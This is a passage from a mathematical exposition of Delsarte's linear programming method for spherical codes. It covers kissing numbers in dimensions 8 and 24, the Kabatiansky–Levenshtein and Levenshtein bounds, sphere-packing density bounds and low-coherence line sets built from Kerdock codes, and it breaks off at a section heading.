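For each fixed t, the values P_k(t) are known, so the constraint is linear in the unknown coefficients. The quantity to minimise is also linear, so this is a linear program with infinitely many constraints. In practice, one imposes the constraint at finitely many values of t, solves the program on a computer, and weakens the result slightly to cover any violations between those values. The Delsarte bound is the lowest bound that test polynomials of any degree can give for the chosen n and s.

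Every linear program has a dual, a second program that bounds the first from the other side. Here the unknowns of the dual describe distances between pairs of points. For a code C and an inner product t, let a_t be the number of points at inner product t from a given point, averaged over the points of C. These numbers are non-negative, and 1 plus their sum is the size of the code. Dividing the inequality for P_k by N turns it into

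1 + Σ a_t P_k(t) ≥ 0 for every k ≥ 1.

The dual program maximizes 1 + Σ a_t over all non-negative numbers a_t, with t between −1 and s, that satisfy these inequalities. Every code gives a solution, but there may be other solutions too.

A short calculation connects the two programs. Take any test polynomial with f₀ = 1 and any solution of the dual. Since f(t) ≤ 0 wherever a_t is positive,

f(1) ≥ f(1) + Σ a_t f(t) = Σ f_k (1 + Σ a_t P_k(t)) ≥ 1 + Σ a_t.

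The last step keeps only the term with k = 0, because the others are non-negative. So no test polynomial, whatever its degree, can prove a bound below the total of any dual solution. A single dual solution is therefore enough to show a limit on what the method can prove.

Delsarte's method cannot give the exact kissing number in four dimensions. The largest arrangement has 24 points, as Musin proved in *An Extension of Delsarte's Method* by adding geometric arguments to the linear program. The program alone gives an upper bound of about 25.56, and Boyvalenkov and colleagues report a proof by Arestov and Babenko that no test polynomial does better. Some lists of pair counts with a total above 25 therefore satisfy all of Delsarte's inequalities, or come arbitrarily close, although no arrangement of 25 points exists.

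### Test polynomials of low degree

For a negative threshold, the simplest choice is f = t − s. Its coefficients are f₀ = −s and f₁ = 1, and f(1) = 1 − s, so the theorem gives

A(n, s) ≤ (1 − s)/(−s) = 1 − 1/s.

The squared length of the sum gives the same bound, as one would expect from a polynomial that involves only P₁. A code reaches the bound only if all its inner products equal s, which makes the code a regular simplex.

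At s = 0 this polynomial fails, because f₀ becomes zero. A factor of t + 1 repairs it. The polynomial f = (t + 1)(t − s) = t² + (1 − s)t − s is non-positive from −1 to s, and since t² averages 1/n, its constant coefficient is f₀ = 1/n − s. The other coefficients are f₁ = 1 − s and f₂ = (n − 1)/n. With f(1) = 2(1 − s), this gives

A(n, s) ≤ 2n(1 − s)/(1 − ns) for 0 ≤ s < 1/n.

At s = 0 the bound is 2n, the size of the cross-polytope, so the second-degree polynomial recovers Rankin's result. For s strictly between 0 and 1/n, no code reaches the bound. The only inner products in such a code would be −1 and s, and its vectors would sum to zero, so it would contain an opposite pair x and −x. Any third point would have inner product s with x and therefore −s with −x, which is neither −1 nor s.

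Moving the zero at −1 inwards and making it a double zero gives a better polynomial. Delsarte and colleagues used f = (t − α)²(t − s) with α = −(1 + s)/(1 + ns), which leads to

A(n, s) ≤ n(1 − s)(2 + (n + 1)s)/(1 − ns²) for 0 ≤ s < 1/√n.

In 768 dimensions at s = 0.001, the quadratic polynomial gives an upper bound of 6,614 vectors, and this cubic lowers it to 2,126. The cubic also works for s up to 0.036, while the quadratic works only up to 0.0013. Several codes reach the cubic's bound exactly, including the regular pentagon, a set of 27 points in six dimensions at s = 1/4 and a set of 275 points in 22 dimensions at s = 1/6.

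For nearly orthogonal vectors with coherence ε, the inner products all lie between −ε and ε, so the polynomial f = t² − ε² needs no extra factor. It has f₀ = 1/n − ε², f₂ = (n − 1)/n and f(1) = 1 − ε². The size N of such a set therefore satisfies

N ≤ n(1 − ε²)/(1 − nε²) for ε < 1/√n.

This is the trace inequality again, solved for N. Using a bound for spherical codes instead would give a much weaker result. In 768 dimensions at ε = 0.02, half of the cubic bound is 9,440, compared with 1,108 from the trace inequality, because the cubic bound must also hold for codes with inner products between −1 and −ε, which the two-sided condition excludes.

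A set can reach the two-sided bound only if every pair of its vectors has inner product ε or −ε. The lines through these vectors are then equiangular, meaning that any two form the same angle. The six lines joining opposite corners of the icosahedron are an example, with ε = 1/√5. Others are 28 lines in seven dimensions with ε = 1/3 and 276 lines in 23 dimensions with ε = 1/5. Once ε reaches 1/√n, f₀ is no longer positive, so the method requires polynomials of degree four or more.

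### Kissing numbers in dimensions 8 and 24

These low-degree bounds work only for thresholds that shrink as n grows. In the kissing problem the threshold is fixed at s = 1/2, and in eight dimensions a polynomial of degree six solves it.

The points come from a lattice called E8. They are the 112 vectors with two coordinates equal to ±2 and the other six equal to 0, together with the 128 vectors whose coordinates are all ±1, with an even number of minus signs. All 240 vectors have squared length 8. The inner product of any two is a multiple of 4, so after scaling to unit length, the only inner products between distinct vectors are −1, −1/2, 0 and 1/2. The scaled vectors are therefore a code with threshold 1/2, and the kissing number is at least 240.

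If the Delsarte bound is to equal 240, the test polynomial must vanish at all four of these inner products. The plain product (t + 1)(t + 1/2)t(t − 1/2) does so, and f(1)/f₀ is already 240. But this polynomial is positive between −1/2 and 0, so it covers only codes with no inner products in that gap. Making the zeros at −1/2 and 0 double stops the polynomial from changing sign there:

f(t) = (t + 1)(t + 1/2)² t² (t − 1/2).

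Between −1 and 1/2, the last factor is at most zero and all the others are at least zero, so f(t) ≤ 0 as the theorem requires. Multiplied out, the polynomial is

f(t) = t⁶ + (3/2)t⁵ + (1/4)t⁴ − (3/8)t³ − (1/8)t².

In eight dimensions t², t⁴ and t⁶ average 1/8, 3/80 and 1/64, which gives

f₀ = 1/64 + 3/320 − 1/64 = 3/320.

The other coefficients, f₁ to f₆, follow by working down from the highest power of t. They are 3/40, 15/64, 39/80, 399/640, 9/16 and 33/128, all positive, and f(1) = 2 · (9/4) · 1 · (1/2) = 9/4. The kissing number in eight dimensions is therefore at most (9/4)/(3/320) = 240. E8 attains this bound, so the kissing number is exactly 240.

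The conditions for equality apply to any arrangement of 240 points, without assuming that it comes from E8. Only the inner products −1, −1/2, 0 and 1/2 can occur, and the sums of P₁ to P₆ over all pairs must be zero. The total of 240 and the first three of these equations determine the average number of points at each inner product from a given point: 1 at −1, 56 at −1/2, 126 at 0 and 56 at 1/2. These counts are also an optimal solution of the dual program.

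Levenshtein determined the kissing numbers in eight and 24 dimensions in *On bounds for packings in n-dimensional Euclidean space* (1979). Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane determined them independently. The Soviet journal that published Levenshtein's paper had received it in November 1978. The 1977 paper by Delsarte and colleagues had already listed the arrangements that attain these numbers among its examples of spherical designs, but it did not derive the kissing numbers from them.

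In 24 dimensions the points are the shortest non-zero vectors of the Leech lattice. Pfender and Ziegler describe three types, with 97,152, 1,104 and 98,304 members, for a total of 196,560. After scaling, the inner products between distinct vectors are −1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and 0. The same recipe of single zeros at the two ends and double zeros in between leads to

f(t) = (t + 1)(t + 1/2)²(t + 1/4)² t² (t − 1/4)²(t − 1/2).

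Here f(1) = 2025/1024 and f₀ = 15/1,490,944, so their ratio is exactly 196,560. Bannai and Sloane (1981) proved in *Uniqueness of Certain Spherical Codes* that the best arrangement in each of the two dimensions is essentially unique.

The recipe depends on having an arrangement with very few different inner products, and most dimensions have no suitable candidate. Nor does a polynomial that works in one dimension carry over well to others. In n dimensions, the constant coefficient of the E8 polynomial is

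f₀ = (136 − n²)/(8n(n + 2)(n + 4)).

In four dimensions this gives a bound of 28.8, well above the 25.56 from the best test polynomial. From dimension 12 onwards f₀ is negative, so the polynomial gives no bound. The same eventually happens to every fixed polynomial at a positive threshold. As n grows, the inner products of random pairs concentrate around zero, where f is never positive, so the average f₀ turns negative. Bounding codes at a fixed threshold in all dimensions therefore requires polynomials that change with n. Kabatiansky and Levenshtein found such a family, with growing degree, in 1978.

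## The Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound, 1978

Gauss's rule for computing integrals shows how fast the degree of a test polynomial has to grow. For each j, there are j positive weights, adding up to 1, such that the average of any polynomial of degree at most 2j − 1 over random pairs of points equals the weighted average of its values at the j zeros of P_j. Suppose the largest of these zeros is at most s. A test polynomial f of degree at most 2j − 1 would then be non-positive at all j zeros, so its average f₀ would be non-positive too, which Delsarte's theorem does not allow. Every test polynomial must therefore have degree at least 2j.

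The largest zeros of P₂ and P₃ are 1/√n and √(3/(n + 2)). At the kissing threshold s = 1/2, the degree must therefore be at least 4 from dimension 4 onwards and at least 6 from dimension 10 onwards. As n grows, the zeros of each fixed P_j approach 0, so the required degree keeps increasing. It grows in proportion to n and is about 0.155n at s = 1/2.

Kabatiansky and Levenshtein (1978), in *On Bounds for Packings on a Sphere and in Space*, used polynomials whose degree is at most one above this minimum. The journal received their paper in January 1977. Cohn and Zhao (2012), in *Sphere Packing Bounds via Spherical Codes*, state that Kabatiansky and Levenshtein formulated the linear program for the sphere independently of Delsarte, Goethals and Seidel. For every fixed angle between 0 and 90 degrees, the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound is lower than all earlier bounds once n is large enough.

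### The precedent for binary codes

McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch had already solved the corresponding problem for binary codes in *New upper bounds on the rate of a code* (1977), submitted in April 1976. Let δ = d/n be the minimum fraction of positions in which two distinct codewords differ. Written as vectors with coordinates ±1/√n, distinct codewords have inner products of at most 1 − 2δ. The four authors built test polynomials from two neighbouring Krawtchouk polynomials, K_k and K_{k+1}, with k proportional to n.

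Two facts determine the result. If k = τn with τ below 1/2, the largest zero of K_k, measured on the scale of inner products, tends to 2√(τ(1 − τ)). And the bound that the polynomial proves is, up to slower factors, the number of n-bit strings with exactly k ones. Setting the zero equal to 1 − 2δ gives τ = ½ − √(δ(1 − δ)), and the exponent is

−τ ln τ − (1 − τ) ln(1 − τ).

At δ = 1/4 this is 0.2458 nats per dimension. Elias's older bound gives 0.2767, and the Gilbert–Varshamov lower bound is 0.1308.

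The same paper contains a second bound, which comes from codes whose words all have the same number of ones. Barg (2026), in *Comments on the Recent Improvements of the MRRW Bounds*, notes that this bound is lower than the first for δ below about 0.273 and equal to it above that value. Both steps have counterparts on the sphere.

### The test polynomial

Let m_i be the dimension of the space of spherical harmonics of degree i, and let B_k be the binomial coefficient "n + k − 2 choose k". The Gegenbauer polynomials satisfy the Christoffel–Darboux formula,

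m₀P₀(s)P₀(t) + … + m_kP_k(s)P_k(t) = B_k [P_{k+1}(t)P_k(s) − P_k(t)P_{k+1}(s)]/(t − s).

To prove it, we multiply each term on the left by t − s and apply the recurrence for the P_i. Each term becomes a difference of two neighbouring expressions, and everything cancels except the last one. For k = 1 both sides equal 1 + nst.

The test polynomial is the square of the bracket on the right, divided by t − s:

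f(t) = [P_{k+1}(t)P_k(s) − P_k(t)P_{k+1}(s)]²/(t − s).

The bracket is zero at t = s, so the division leaves a polynomial of degree 2k + 1. For every k, f(t) ≤ 0 when t is below s, as Delsarte's theorem requires, because the numerator is a square and the denominator is negative. The condition on the coefficients is harder to meet, and it determines which k to use.

Write z_k for the largest zero of P_k. These zeros increase with k, and the zeros of P_k and P_{k+1} alternate. Choose k so that s lies between z_k and z_{k+1}. Then s is above every zero of P₀, …, P_k, so all of these polynomials are positive at s. But s lies between the two largest zeros of P_{k+1}, so P_{k+1}(s) is negative. Now split f into two factors. The first is the bracket itself, which equals

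P_k(s)P_{k+1}(t) + |P_{k+1}(s)|P_k(t),

a combination of two Gegenbauer polynomials with positive coefficients. The other factor is the bracket divided by t − s. By the Christoffel–Darboux formula it equals the sum of the terms m_iP_i(s)P_i(t), divided by B_k, and its coefficients are positive too.

Multiplying the two factors produces no negative coefficients. The matrices with entries P_i(⟨x, y⟩) and P_j(⟨x, y⟩) are both positive semidefinite, and by Schur's product theorem, so is their entrywise product. By Schoenberg's theorem, P_iP_j is therefore a combination of Gegenbauer polynomials with non-negative coefficients, and the same is true of f.

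The constant coefficient f₀ is the average of f over random pairs. The average of P_iP_j is 0 for i ≠ j and 1/m_i for i = j. Only P_k appears in both factors, so a single term survives:

f₀ = P_k(s)|P_{k+1}(s)|/B_k.

This is positive, so f is a valid test polynomial. Since every P_i equals 1 at t = 1, its value there is (P_k(s) + |P_{k+1}(s)|)²/(1 − s). With u = P_k(s)/|P_{k+1}(s)|, the theorem gives

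A(n, s) ≤ (u + 2 + 1/u) B_k/(1 − s).

As s increases from z_k to z_{k+1}, u takes every positive value. The factor in brackets is smallest at u = 1, where it equals 4. Since A(n, s) never decreases as s grows, the bound at the next value of s where u = 1 also holds for any smaller s. Barg and Nogin use this in *Spectral approach to linear programming bounds on codes* to derive the bound 4B_k/(1 − z_{k+1}) for every s up to z_k, and they note that it coincides with the original 1978 bound.

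The kissing number in eight dimensions shows how the polynomial works in a small case. There P₂(1/2) = 1/7 and P₃(1/2) = −1/28, so k = 2 and u = 4, while B₂ = 28. The upper bound is 6.25 · 28/(1/2) = 350, compared with the true value of 240. Up to a constant factor, the polynomial is

f(t) = (t − 1/2)(20t² + 14t + 1)².

Its double zeros are at about −0.08 and −0.62. The polynomial that proves the exact value has double zeros at 0 and −1/2 and another zero at −1. In 24 dimensions the recipe uses k = 4 and gives 290,974, while the true value is 196,560. These bounds are only moderately worse than the exact values, and they can be constructed without knowing the best arrangement.

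### The largest zero and the exponent

How large k has to be for a given s depends on the position of the largest zero. Barg and Nogin find it with a matrix. The polynomials p_i = √m_i P_i are orthonormal, and their recurrence has the symmetric form

t p_i = c_i p_{i+1} + c_{i−1} p_{i−1}, with c_i² = (i + 1)(n + i − 2)/((n + 2i)(n + 2i − 2)).

The zeros of P_k are the eigenvalues of the k × k matrix that has c₀, …, c_{k−2} directly above and directly below the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If λ is a zero of P_k, the recurrence shows that (p₀(λ), …, p_{k−1}(λ)) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Since P_k has k zeros, these are all the eigenvalues, and z_k is the largest.

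Simple estimates of the largest eigenvalue are enough. The entries of the matrix are non-negative, so the eigenvalue is at most the largest row sum, which is at most 2c_{k−2} because the c_i increase with i. For an estimate from below, take a vector whose last r entries are equal and whose other entries are zero. It shows that the eigenvalue is at least 2/r times the sum of the last r − 1 of the c_i. Let k = an, and let r grow with n but more slowly. All the c_i involved then tend to the same limit, √(a(1 + a))/(1 + 2a), and the two estimates meet:

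z_k → 2√(a(1 + a))/(1 + 2a).

According to *Some new asymptotic properties for the zeros*, Moak, Saff and Varga obtained limits of this kind for the wider family of Jacobi polynomials.

The limit increases from 0 to 1 as a grows, so each threshold s between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one a. Setting the limit equal to s and squaring gives 1 − s² = 1/(1 + 2a)², or

a = ½((1 − s²)^(−1/2) − 1).

The factor 4/(1 − z_{k+1}) tends to a constant and has no effect on the exponent. Stirling's formula for factorials, applied to B_k, then gives the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound:

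(1/n) ln A(n, s) ≤ (1 + a) ln(1 + a) − a ln a + o(1).

For the kissing number, 1 − s² = 3/4, so a = 0.0774 and the exponent is 0.2782. The greedy exponent is 0.1438, which is 0.1344 lower. Many papers state the same result in terms of the minimum angle θ, using 1 + a = (1 + sin θ)/(2 sin θ) and a = (1 − sin θ)/(2 sin θ).

### The exponent as a dimension

The number B_k has a meaning of its own. The space of spherical harmonics of degree k has dimension

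m_k = B_k (n + 2k − 2)/(n + k − 2),

which is between one and two times B_k. Counting all harmonics of degree at most k multiplies this by no more than k + 1. The Kabatiansky–Levenshtein exponent is therefore the growth rate of the dimension of a space of polynomials on the sphere. Barg explains the corresponding fact for binary codes by attaching a vector in such a space to every codeword, and the same argument works on the sphere.

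Let D be the number of basis harmonics of degree at most k, and let Λ = z_{k+1}. Let G(t) be the sum in the Christoffel–Darboux formula with s replaced by Λ, divided by its value at t = 1. By the addition formula, each P_i(⟨x, y⟩) is a sum of products of harmonics at x and at y, and P_i(Λ) is positive for i ≤ k. So G(⟨x, y⟩) is the inner product of two unit vectors u_x and u_y in D-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each basis harmonic.

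Now consider a code with N points and threshold s < Λ. Writing t for ⟨x, y⟩ and summing over all ordered pairs of points, three facts hold:

- Σ G(t)² ≥ N²/D, by the trace inequality applied to the N vectors u_x.
- Σ (t − Λ)G(t)² ≥ 0. Since P_{k+1}(Λ) = 0, the function (t − Λ)G(t) is a positive multiple of P_{k+1}(t). Multiplying it by G(t) gives non-negative Gegenbauer coefficients.
- Σ (t − s)G(t)² ≤ N(1 − s), because only the N pairs with x = y make a positive contribution.

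Since t − s = (t − Λ) + (Λ − s), the first two facts show that the sum in the third is at least (Λ − s)N²/D. Hence

N ≤ D(1 − s)/(Λ − s).

If the vectors u_x were exactly orthogonal, N could not exceed D. The fraction appears because they are only approximately orthogonal on average. Choosing a slightly larger than the equation for s requires keeps the fraction bounded, and the resulting increase in the exponent can be made arbitrarily small. In August 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent by attaching a subspace to each point instead of a single vector.

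### Small thresholds

When s is small, a is close to s²/4 and the exponent is close to a(1 − ln a). To leading order, it is

(s²/4) ln(4e/s²).

At s = 0.1 this approximation gives 0.0175, and the exact formula gives 0.0176. The greedy exponent there is 0.0050, smaller by a factor of 3.5.

For nearly orthogonal vectors, the greedy exponent is about s²/2, so the ratio of the upper exponent to the lower one is about ½ + ln(2/s). Because of the logarithm, this ratio grows without limit as s shrinks, and the relative uncertainty is greatest near orthogonality. In 10,000 dimensions at s = 0.1, the upper exponent corresponds to about 10^76 vectors, ignoring slower-growing factors, while the greedy bound guarantees about 10^23.

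Using the two-sided condition directly does not improve the exponent in this construction, though it helped a great deal at coherences below 1/√n. Barg and Nogin carry out the construction for this case too, treating each vector and its negative as a single line. The suitable polynomials are then functions of t², and the matrix and its eigenvalues change accordingly, but the final equation for a is the same. This family of polynomials therefore gives the same exponential upper bound for vectors with coherence at most s as for spherical codes with threshold s.

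### Restricting the code to a cap

For large s, it is better to apply the bound to the part of the code inside a spherical cap than to the whole sphere at once. An inequality that Sidelnikov found in 1974 makes this possible. The points in the cap are further apart when viewed from its axis.

Choose a height r between 0 and 1 and a random unit vector c, and keep the code points whose inner product with c is just above r. They lie in a thin ring around c, at the rim of a cap. If the ring takes up a fraction q of the sphere's area, it contains Nq of the N code points on average, so some choice of c gives at least that many. Each point in the ring is approximately rc + √(1 − r²)x′, where x′ is a unit vector orthogonal to c. For two such points, ⟨x, y⟩ is about r² + (1 − r²)⟨x′, y′⟩, and since this is at most s,

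⟨x′, y′⟩ ≤ t, where t = (s − r²)/(1 − r²),

up to an error that vanishes as the ring becomes thinner. The vectors x′ are therefore a spherical code in n − 1 dimensions with a smaller threshold t. It follows that N is at most A(n − 1, t)/q, again up to a small change in t.

The price is the factor 1/q. The fraction q shrinks like (1 − r²)^(n/2), and solving the equation for t gives 1 − r² = (1 − s)/(1 − t). Moving from s to t therefore adds ½ ln((1 − t)/(1 − s)) to the exponent. Write E(t) for the exponent of the direct bound at threshold t. The improved exponent is the minimum of

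E(t) + ½ ln((1 − t)/(1 − s))

over all t from 0 to s.

Whether a smaller t helps depends on the slope of E. For small t it is nearly flat, so lowering the threshold saves less than it costs. The saving and the cost balance at the angle θ that satisfies

cos θ ln((1 + sin θ)/(1 − sin θ)) = (1 + cos θ) sin θ,

which Sardari and Zargar (2020), in *New Upper Bounds for Spherical Codes and Packings*, give as 62.997 degrees. Its cosine is 0.454. For larger minimum angles, the direct bound is the better of the two. For smaller ones, the best choice is always t = 0.454, whatever the value of s, and the exponent becomes −½ ln(1 − s) − 0.0687. The cut-off for binary codes is the same one in other terms: δ = 0.273 corresponds to an inner product of 1 − 2δ = 0.454, and the same equation determines both.

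The kissing number problem has a minimum angle of 60 degrees, just inside the range where the cap helps. The best cap has an angular radius of about 73 degrees. It lowers the direct exponent from 0.2782 to 0.2339 but adds back 0.0440, for a total of 0.2779. In 1,000 dimensions this improves the bound by a factor of only 1.4. At s = 0.9, where the minimum angle is about 26 degrees, the factor is about a billion.

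| Threshold s | Greedy exponent | Direct upper exponent | After the cap step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0176 | 0.0176 |
| 0.25 | 0.0323 | 0.0839 | 0.0839 |
| 0.5 | 0.1438 | 0.2782 | 0.2779 |
| 0.75 | 0.4133 | 0.6350 | 0.6245 |
| 0.9 | 0.8304 | 1.1036 | 1.0826 |

The cap step adds a geometric argument to the linear program, but it does not give a better exponent than test functions alone. For every angle below 62.997 degrees, Sardari and Zargar constructed a single test function on the original sphere that gives the same exponent as the two steps together. Delsarte's method can therefore prove all the upper exponents in the table, but these are not the best exponents it can prove. The constructions are feasible solutions of the linear program, and their derivation does not show that they are optimal. Salmon has since shown that the optimum at s = 1/2 is 0.2749.

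### From spherical codes to sphere packings

An upper bound on kissing arrangements also limits how densely balls can fill space. Since a packing of density D yields a kissing arrangement of at least 2^n D balls,

D ≤ 2^(−n) A(n, 1/2).

The exponent of 0.2779 nats equals 0.4009 bits, so the density of any packing in n dimensions is at most 2^(−0.5991n + o(n)). OpenAI gives the constant as 0.59905576, and papers often round it to 0.599.

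Kabatiansky and Levenshtein used a slightly different conversion, which goes through one extra dimension. Take a packing of balls of radius 1 and place it on a flat n-dimensional slice through the middle of a sphere of radius R in n + 1 dimensions. After a suitable shift, at least DRⁿ of the ball centres lie inside the sphere. Move each of them straight up, at right angles to the slice, until it meets the sphere. This cannot bring two centres closer together, so they remain at least 2 apart. Seen from the middle of the sphere, the angle between them is at least θ, where sin(θ/2) = 1/R. Therefore

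D ≤ sinⁿ(θ/2) A(n + 1, θ),

where A(n + 1, θ) stands for the largest code with minimum angle θ. The radius R is free, so θ can be any angle up to 180 degrees. A large θ makes the code small but the first factor large. With the direct bound for A, the best compromise is θ = 1.0995 radians, the same 63 degrees as in the cap step, and the result is again 0.5991.

The two routes agree because they minimise the same quantity. Since sin²(θ/2) = (1 − t)/2 for t = cos θ, the exponent of the packing bound is

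E(t) + ½ ln((1 − t)/2).

This differs from the expression in the cap step only by a term independent of t. A packing of flat space is in effect the limit of a spherical code as its minimum angle shrinks to zero, and the conversion from one to the other is the cap step taken to this limit. So applying the cap step before the conversion does not improve the packing bound if θ is already optimal. It only makes every smaller angle give the same bound.

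Cohn and Zhao later showed that the extra dimension is unnecessary for angles of at least 60 degrees. They place a sphere of radius R ≤ 2 in the n-dimensional space itself and push the centres inside it radially outwards. This leaves the exponent unchanged but lowers the bound by an average factor of 1.2635, the factor by which the 1978 bound on codes at 63 degrees grows with each added dimension.

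Before 1978 the best packing exponent was 0.5237, from Levenshtein's *Maximal packing density of n-dimensional Euclidean space with equal balls* (1975). Levenshtein had also obtained it from a bound on spherical caps. In 1,000 dimensions, the difference between this exponent and the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein exponent amounts to a factor of about 5 × 10^22. When Cohn and Zhao compared the known packing bounds, however, the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein method gave the lowest bound only from dimension 115 onwards.

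## Bounds for a given dimension since 1979

The Kabatiansky–Levenshtein polynomials have nearly the lowest degree that can work, but other polynomials of similar degree give better bounds. Levenshtein found the best ones and used them to derive a formula that bounds A(n, s) for every dimension n and threshold s. The formula lowers the 1978 bound on the kissing number from 350 to the exact value of 240 in eight dimensions, and from 290,974 to the exact value of 196,560 in 24 dimensions.

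### The Levenshtein bound

The 1978 polynomials have the form f(t) = (t − s)A(t)², which is never positive below s, whatever the polynomial A is. To find the best A of a given degree, scale it so that A(1) = 1. Then f(1) = 1 − s is fixed, and the bound f(1)/f₀ is lowest when f₀, the average of (t − s)A(t)² over random pairs, is largest. Adding a small multiple of (1 − t)U(t) to A, where U is any polynomial of lower degree than A, keeps A(1) = 1. At the maximum, such a change has no first-order effect on f₀, so the average of

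(t − s)A(t) · (1 − t)U(t)

must be zero for every such U. Boyvalenkov, Cherkashin and colleagues (2026), in *Levenshtein-type bounds for (a, b)-avoiding spherical codes*, use a condition of this kind for codes whose inner products avoid a chosen interval. Without that interval, it leads to Levenshtein's polynomials.

The factor 1 − t changes which polynomials are orthogonal. Jacobi polynomials are orthogonal with respect to the weight (1 − t)^α (1 + t)^β, and the Gegenbauer polynomials are the case α = β = (n − 3)/2. The best A is again a Christoffel–Darboux sum, but its terms are the Jacobi polynomials with α increased by one. This gives test polynomials of odd degree. For even degrees, Levenshtein used f(t) = (t + 1)(t − s)A(t)², which increases both α and β by one.

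The resulting bound has one piece for each degree. With B_k again standing for the binomial coefficient "n + k − 2 choose k", the pieces for degrees 2k − 1 and 2k are

L_{2k−1} = B_{k−1} [ (n + 2k − 3)/(n − 1) − (P_{k−1}(s) − P_k(s)) / ((1 − s)P_k(s)) ],

L_{2k} = B_k [ (n + 2k − 1)/(n − 1) − (1 + s)(P_k(s) − P_{k+1}(s)) / ((1 − s)(P_k(s) + P_{k+1}(s))) ].

The largest zeros of the two neighbouring families of Jacobi polynomials determine which piece applies. Let λ_k be the largest zero of the degree-k polynomial with only α raised, which is also the largest t below 1 at which P_k(t) = P_{k+1}(t). Let μ_k be the largest zero of the degree-k polynomial with both α and β raised, which is the Gegenbauer polynomial for n + 2 dimensions, and set μ₀ = −1. Then μ₀ < λ₁ < μ₁ < λ₂ < μ₂ < ⋯, and L_{2k−1} applies from μ_{k−1} to λ_k, while L_{2k} applies from λ_k to μ_k.

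For k = 1, the values B₀ = 1, P₀ = 1 and P₁ = s give

L₁ = 1 − (1 − s)/((1 − s)s) = 1 − 1/s,

the bound for negative thresholds. It applies up to λ₁ = −1/n, where it equals n + 1, the size of the simplex. The second piece is 2n(1 − s)/(1 − ns), from the quadratic test polynomial, and applies from −1/n to 0. The third is the bound from the cubic of Delsarte and colleagues, and it applies from 0 to (√(n + 3) − 1)/(n + 2). In eight dimensions, the kissing threshold s = 1/2 is exactly μ₃, where L₆ and L₇ both equal 240. The formula needs only a few values of P_k at s, which the recurrence supplies, so it is easy to evaluate even in thousands of dimensions.

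Sidelnikov proved that no test polynomial of the same or lower degree gives a better bound. The reason is another rule for computing averages, like Gauss's. Let m be the degree of Levenshtein's polynomial. There are positive weights, w₀ at t = 1 and w_i at each zero t_i of the polynomial between −1 and s, such that every polynomial g of degree at most m has the average

g₀ = w₀ g(1) + Σ w_i g(t_i).

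If g is a test polynomial, every g(t_i) is at most zero, so g₀ ≤ w₀ g(1) and the bound g(1)/g₀ is at least 1/w₀. Levenshtein's polynomial attains 1/w₀ because it vanishes at every t_i. According to the survey by Boyvalenkov and colleagues, later work extended the result to test polynomials of degree up to m + 2.

Polynomials of higher degree can sometimes improve the Levenshtein bound, and the same weights can be used to tell when. The ratios w_i/w₀ are a candidate solution of the dual program, where each stands for the number of points whose inner product with a given point is t_i. They satisfy Delsarte's inequalities with equality for k = 1, …, m. If they also satisfy the inequalities for all k > m, the Levenshtein bound equals the Delsarte bound. If the inequality fails for some k = j, a test polynomial of degree j improves the bound.

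In four dimensions, for example, Levenshtein's polynomial has degree 5 and gives a bound of 26 on the kissing number. Its zeros are 1/2, −0.211 and −0.789. The corresponding numbers of points, relative to a given point, are about 9.45, 11.32 and 4.23, which add up to 26 when the given point is included. These numbers satisfy the inequalities up to k = 8, but at k = 9 the quantity that should be non-negative is about −1.15. A polynomial of degree 9 therefore proves a bound below 26.

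### Sets of lines with small coherence

For nearly orthogonal vectors, the polynomial t² − ε² gives the bound n(1 − ε²)/(1 − nε²), which becomes infinite at ε = 1/√n. The next polynomial to try is

f(t) = t²(t² − ε²),

which is also non-positive between −ε and ε. Since t² and t⁴ average 1/n and 3/(n(n + 2)), its constant coefficient is f₀ = (3 − (n + 2)ε²)/(n(n + 2)). The coefficient of P₂ is a positive multiple of 6/(n + 4) − ε², and the coefficient of P₄ is positive. All the conditions therefore hold when ε² < 3/(n + 2), and the size N of the set satisfies

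N ≤ n(n + 2)(1 − ε²)/(3 − (n + 2)ε²).

Both bounds equal n(n + 1)/2 at ε = 1/√(n + 2). The 28 equiangular lines in seven dimensions and the 276 in 23 dimensions attain this value. For larger ε, the degree-four bound is lower.

At ε = 1/2 the bound applies to kissing arrangements made up of opposite pairs. Doubling it to count points instead of lines gives 24, 72, 126 and 240 in dimensions four, six, seven and eight, and known arrangements attain all four values. In dimension five it gives 42, but *Improved Linear Programming Bounds for Antipodal Spherical Codes* (Anstreicher, 2002) cites a proof that no such arrangement has 42 points, which lowers the limit to 40. So any kissing arrangement with more than 40 points in five dimensions, 72 in six or 126 in seven must contain a point without its opposite.

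At ε = 1/√n the degree-four bound equals n(n + 2)/2, and a set of exactly this size exists whenever n is a power of 4. Calderbank, Cameron, Kantor and Seidel studied these sets in 1997 and connected them with the Kerdock codes, a family of nonlinear binary codes. Each set consists of n/2 + 1 orthonormal bases with n vectors each. The bases are mutually unbiased, meaning that any two vectors from different bases have inner product 1/√n or −1/√n.

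To construct them, let n = 2^m with m even, and label the n coordinates by the binary strings x of length m. One basis consists of the coordinate axes. Each of the others comes from a quadratic form Q, a sum of products x_i x_j modulo 2. For every binary string b of length m, the basis contains the vector whose coordinate at x is

(−1)^(Q(x) + b·x)/√n,

where b·x = b₁x₁ + … + b_m x_m. Two vectors with the same Q and different b are orthogonal, because their signs agree at exactly half of the coordinates. Every vector has inner product ±1/√n with each axis.

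Now take vectors from two different forms Q and Q′. Their inner product is S/n, where S is the sum of (−1)^q(x) over all x, and q is Q + Q′ plus a linear term. Squaring the sum and substituting x + y for the second variable gives

S² = Σ_y (−1)^q(y) Σ_x (−1)^B(x,y), with B(x, y) = q(x + y) + q(x) + q(y).

For a fixed y, B is linear in x, so the inner sum is n if B(x, y) = 0 for all x, and 0 otherwise. If y = 0 is the only y for which B(x, y) = 0 for all x, then S² = n and the inner product is ±1/√n, as required. For every even m, Kerdock's construction gives the n/2 quadratic forms needed, with the sum of any two satisfying this condition.

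In four dimensions, the two forms are 0 and x₁x₂. The first gives the vectors with coordinates ±1/2 and an even number of minus signs, and the second gives those with an odd number. These vectors and the coordinate axes span 12 lines, whose 24 unit vectors are the best kissing arrangement in four dimensions.

For n = 4,096, there are 2,049 bases, which together contain 8,392,704 lines with coherence 1/64. At most 4,096 lines can be exactly orthogonal. The greedy argument guarantees only four vectors at this coherence, because a random vector's inner product with a given vector exceeds 1/64 in absolute value about 32% of the time.

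### Solving the program by computer

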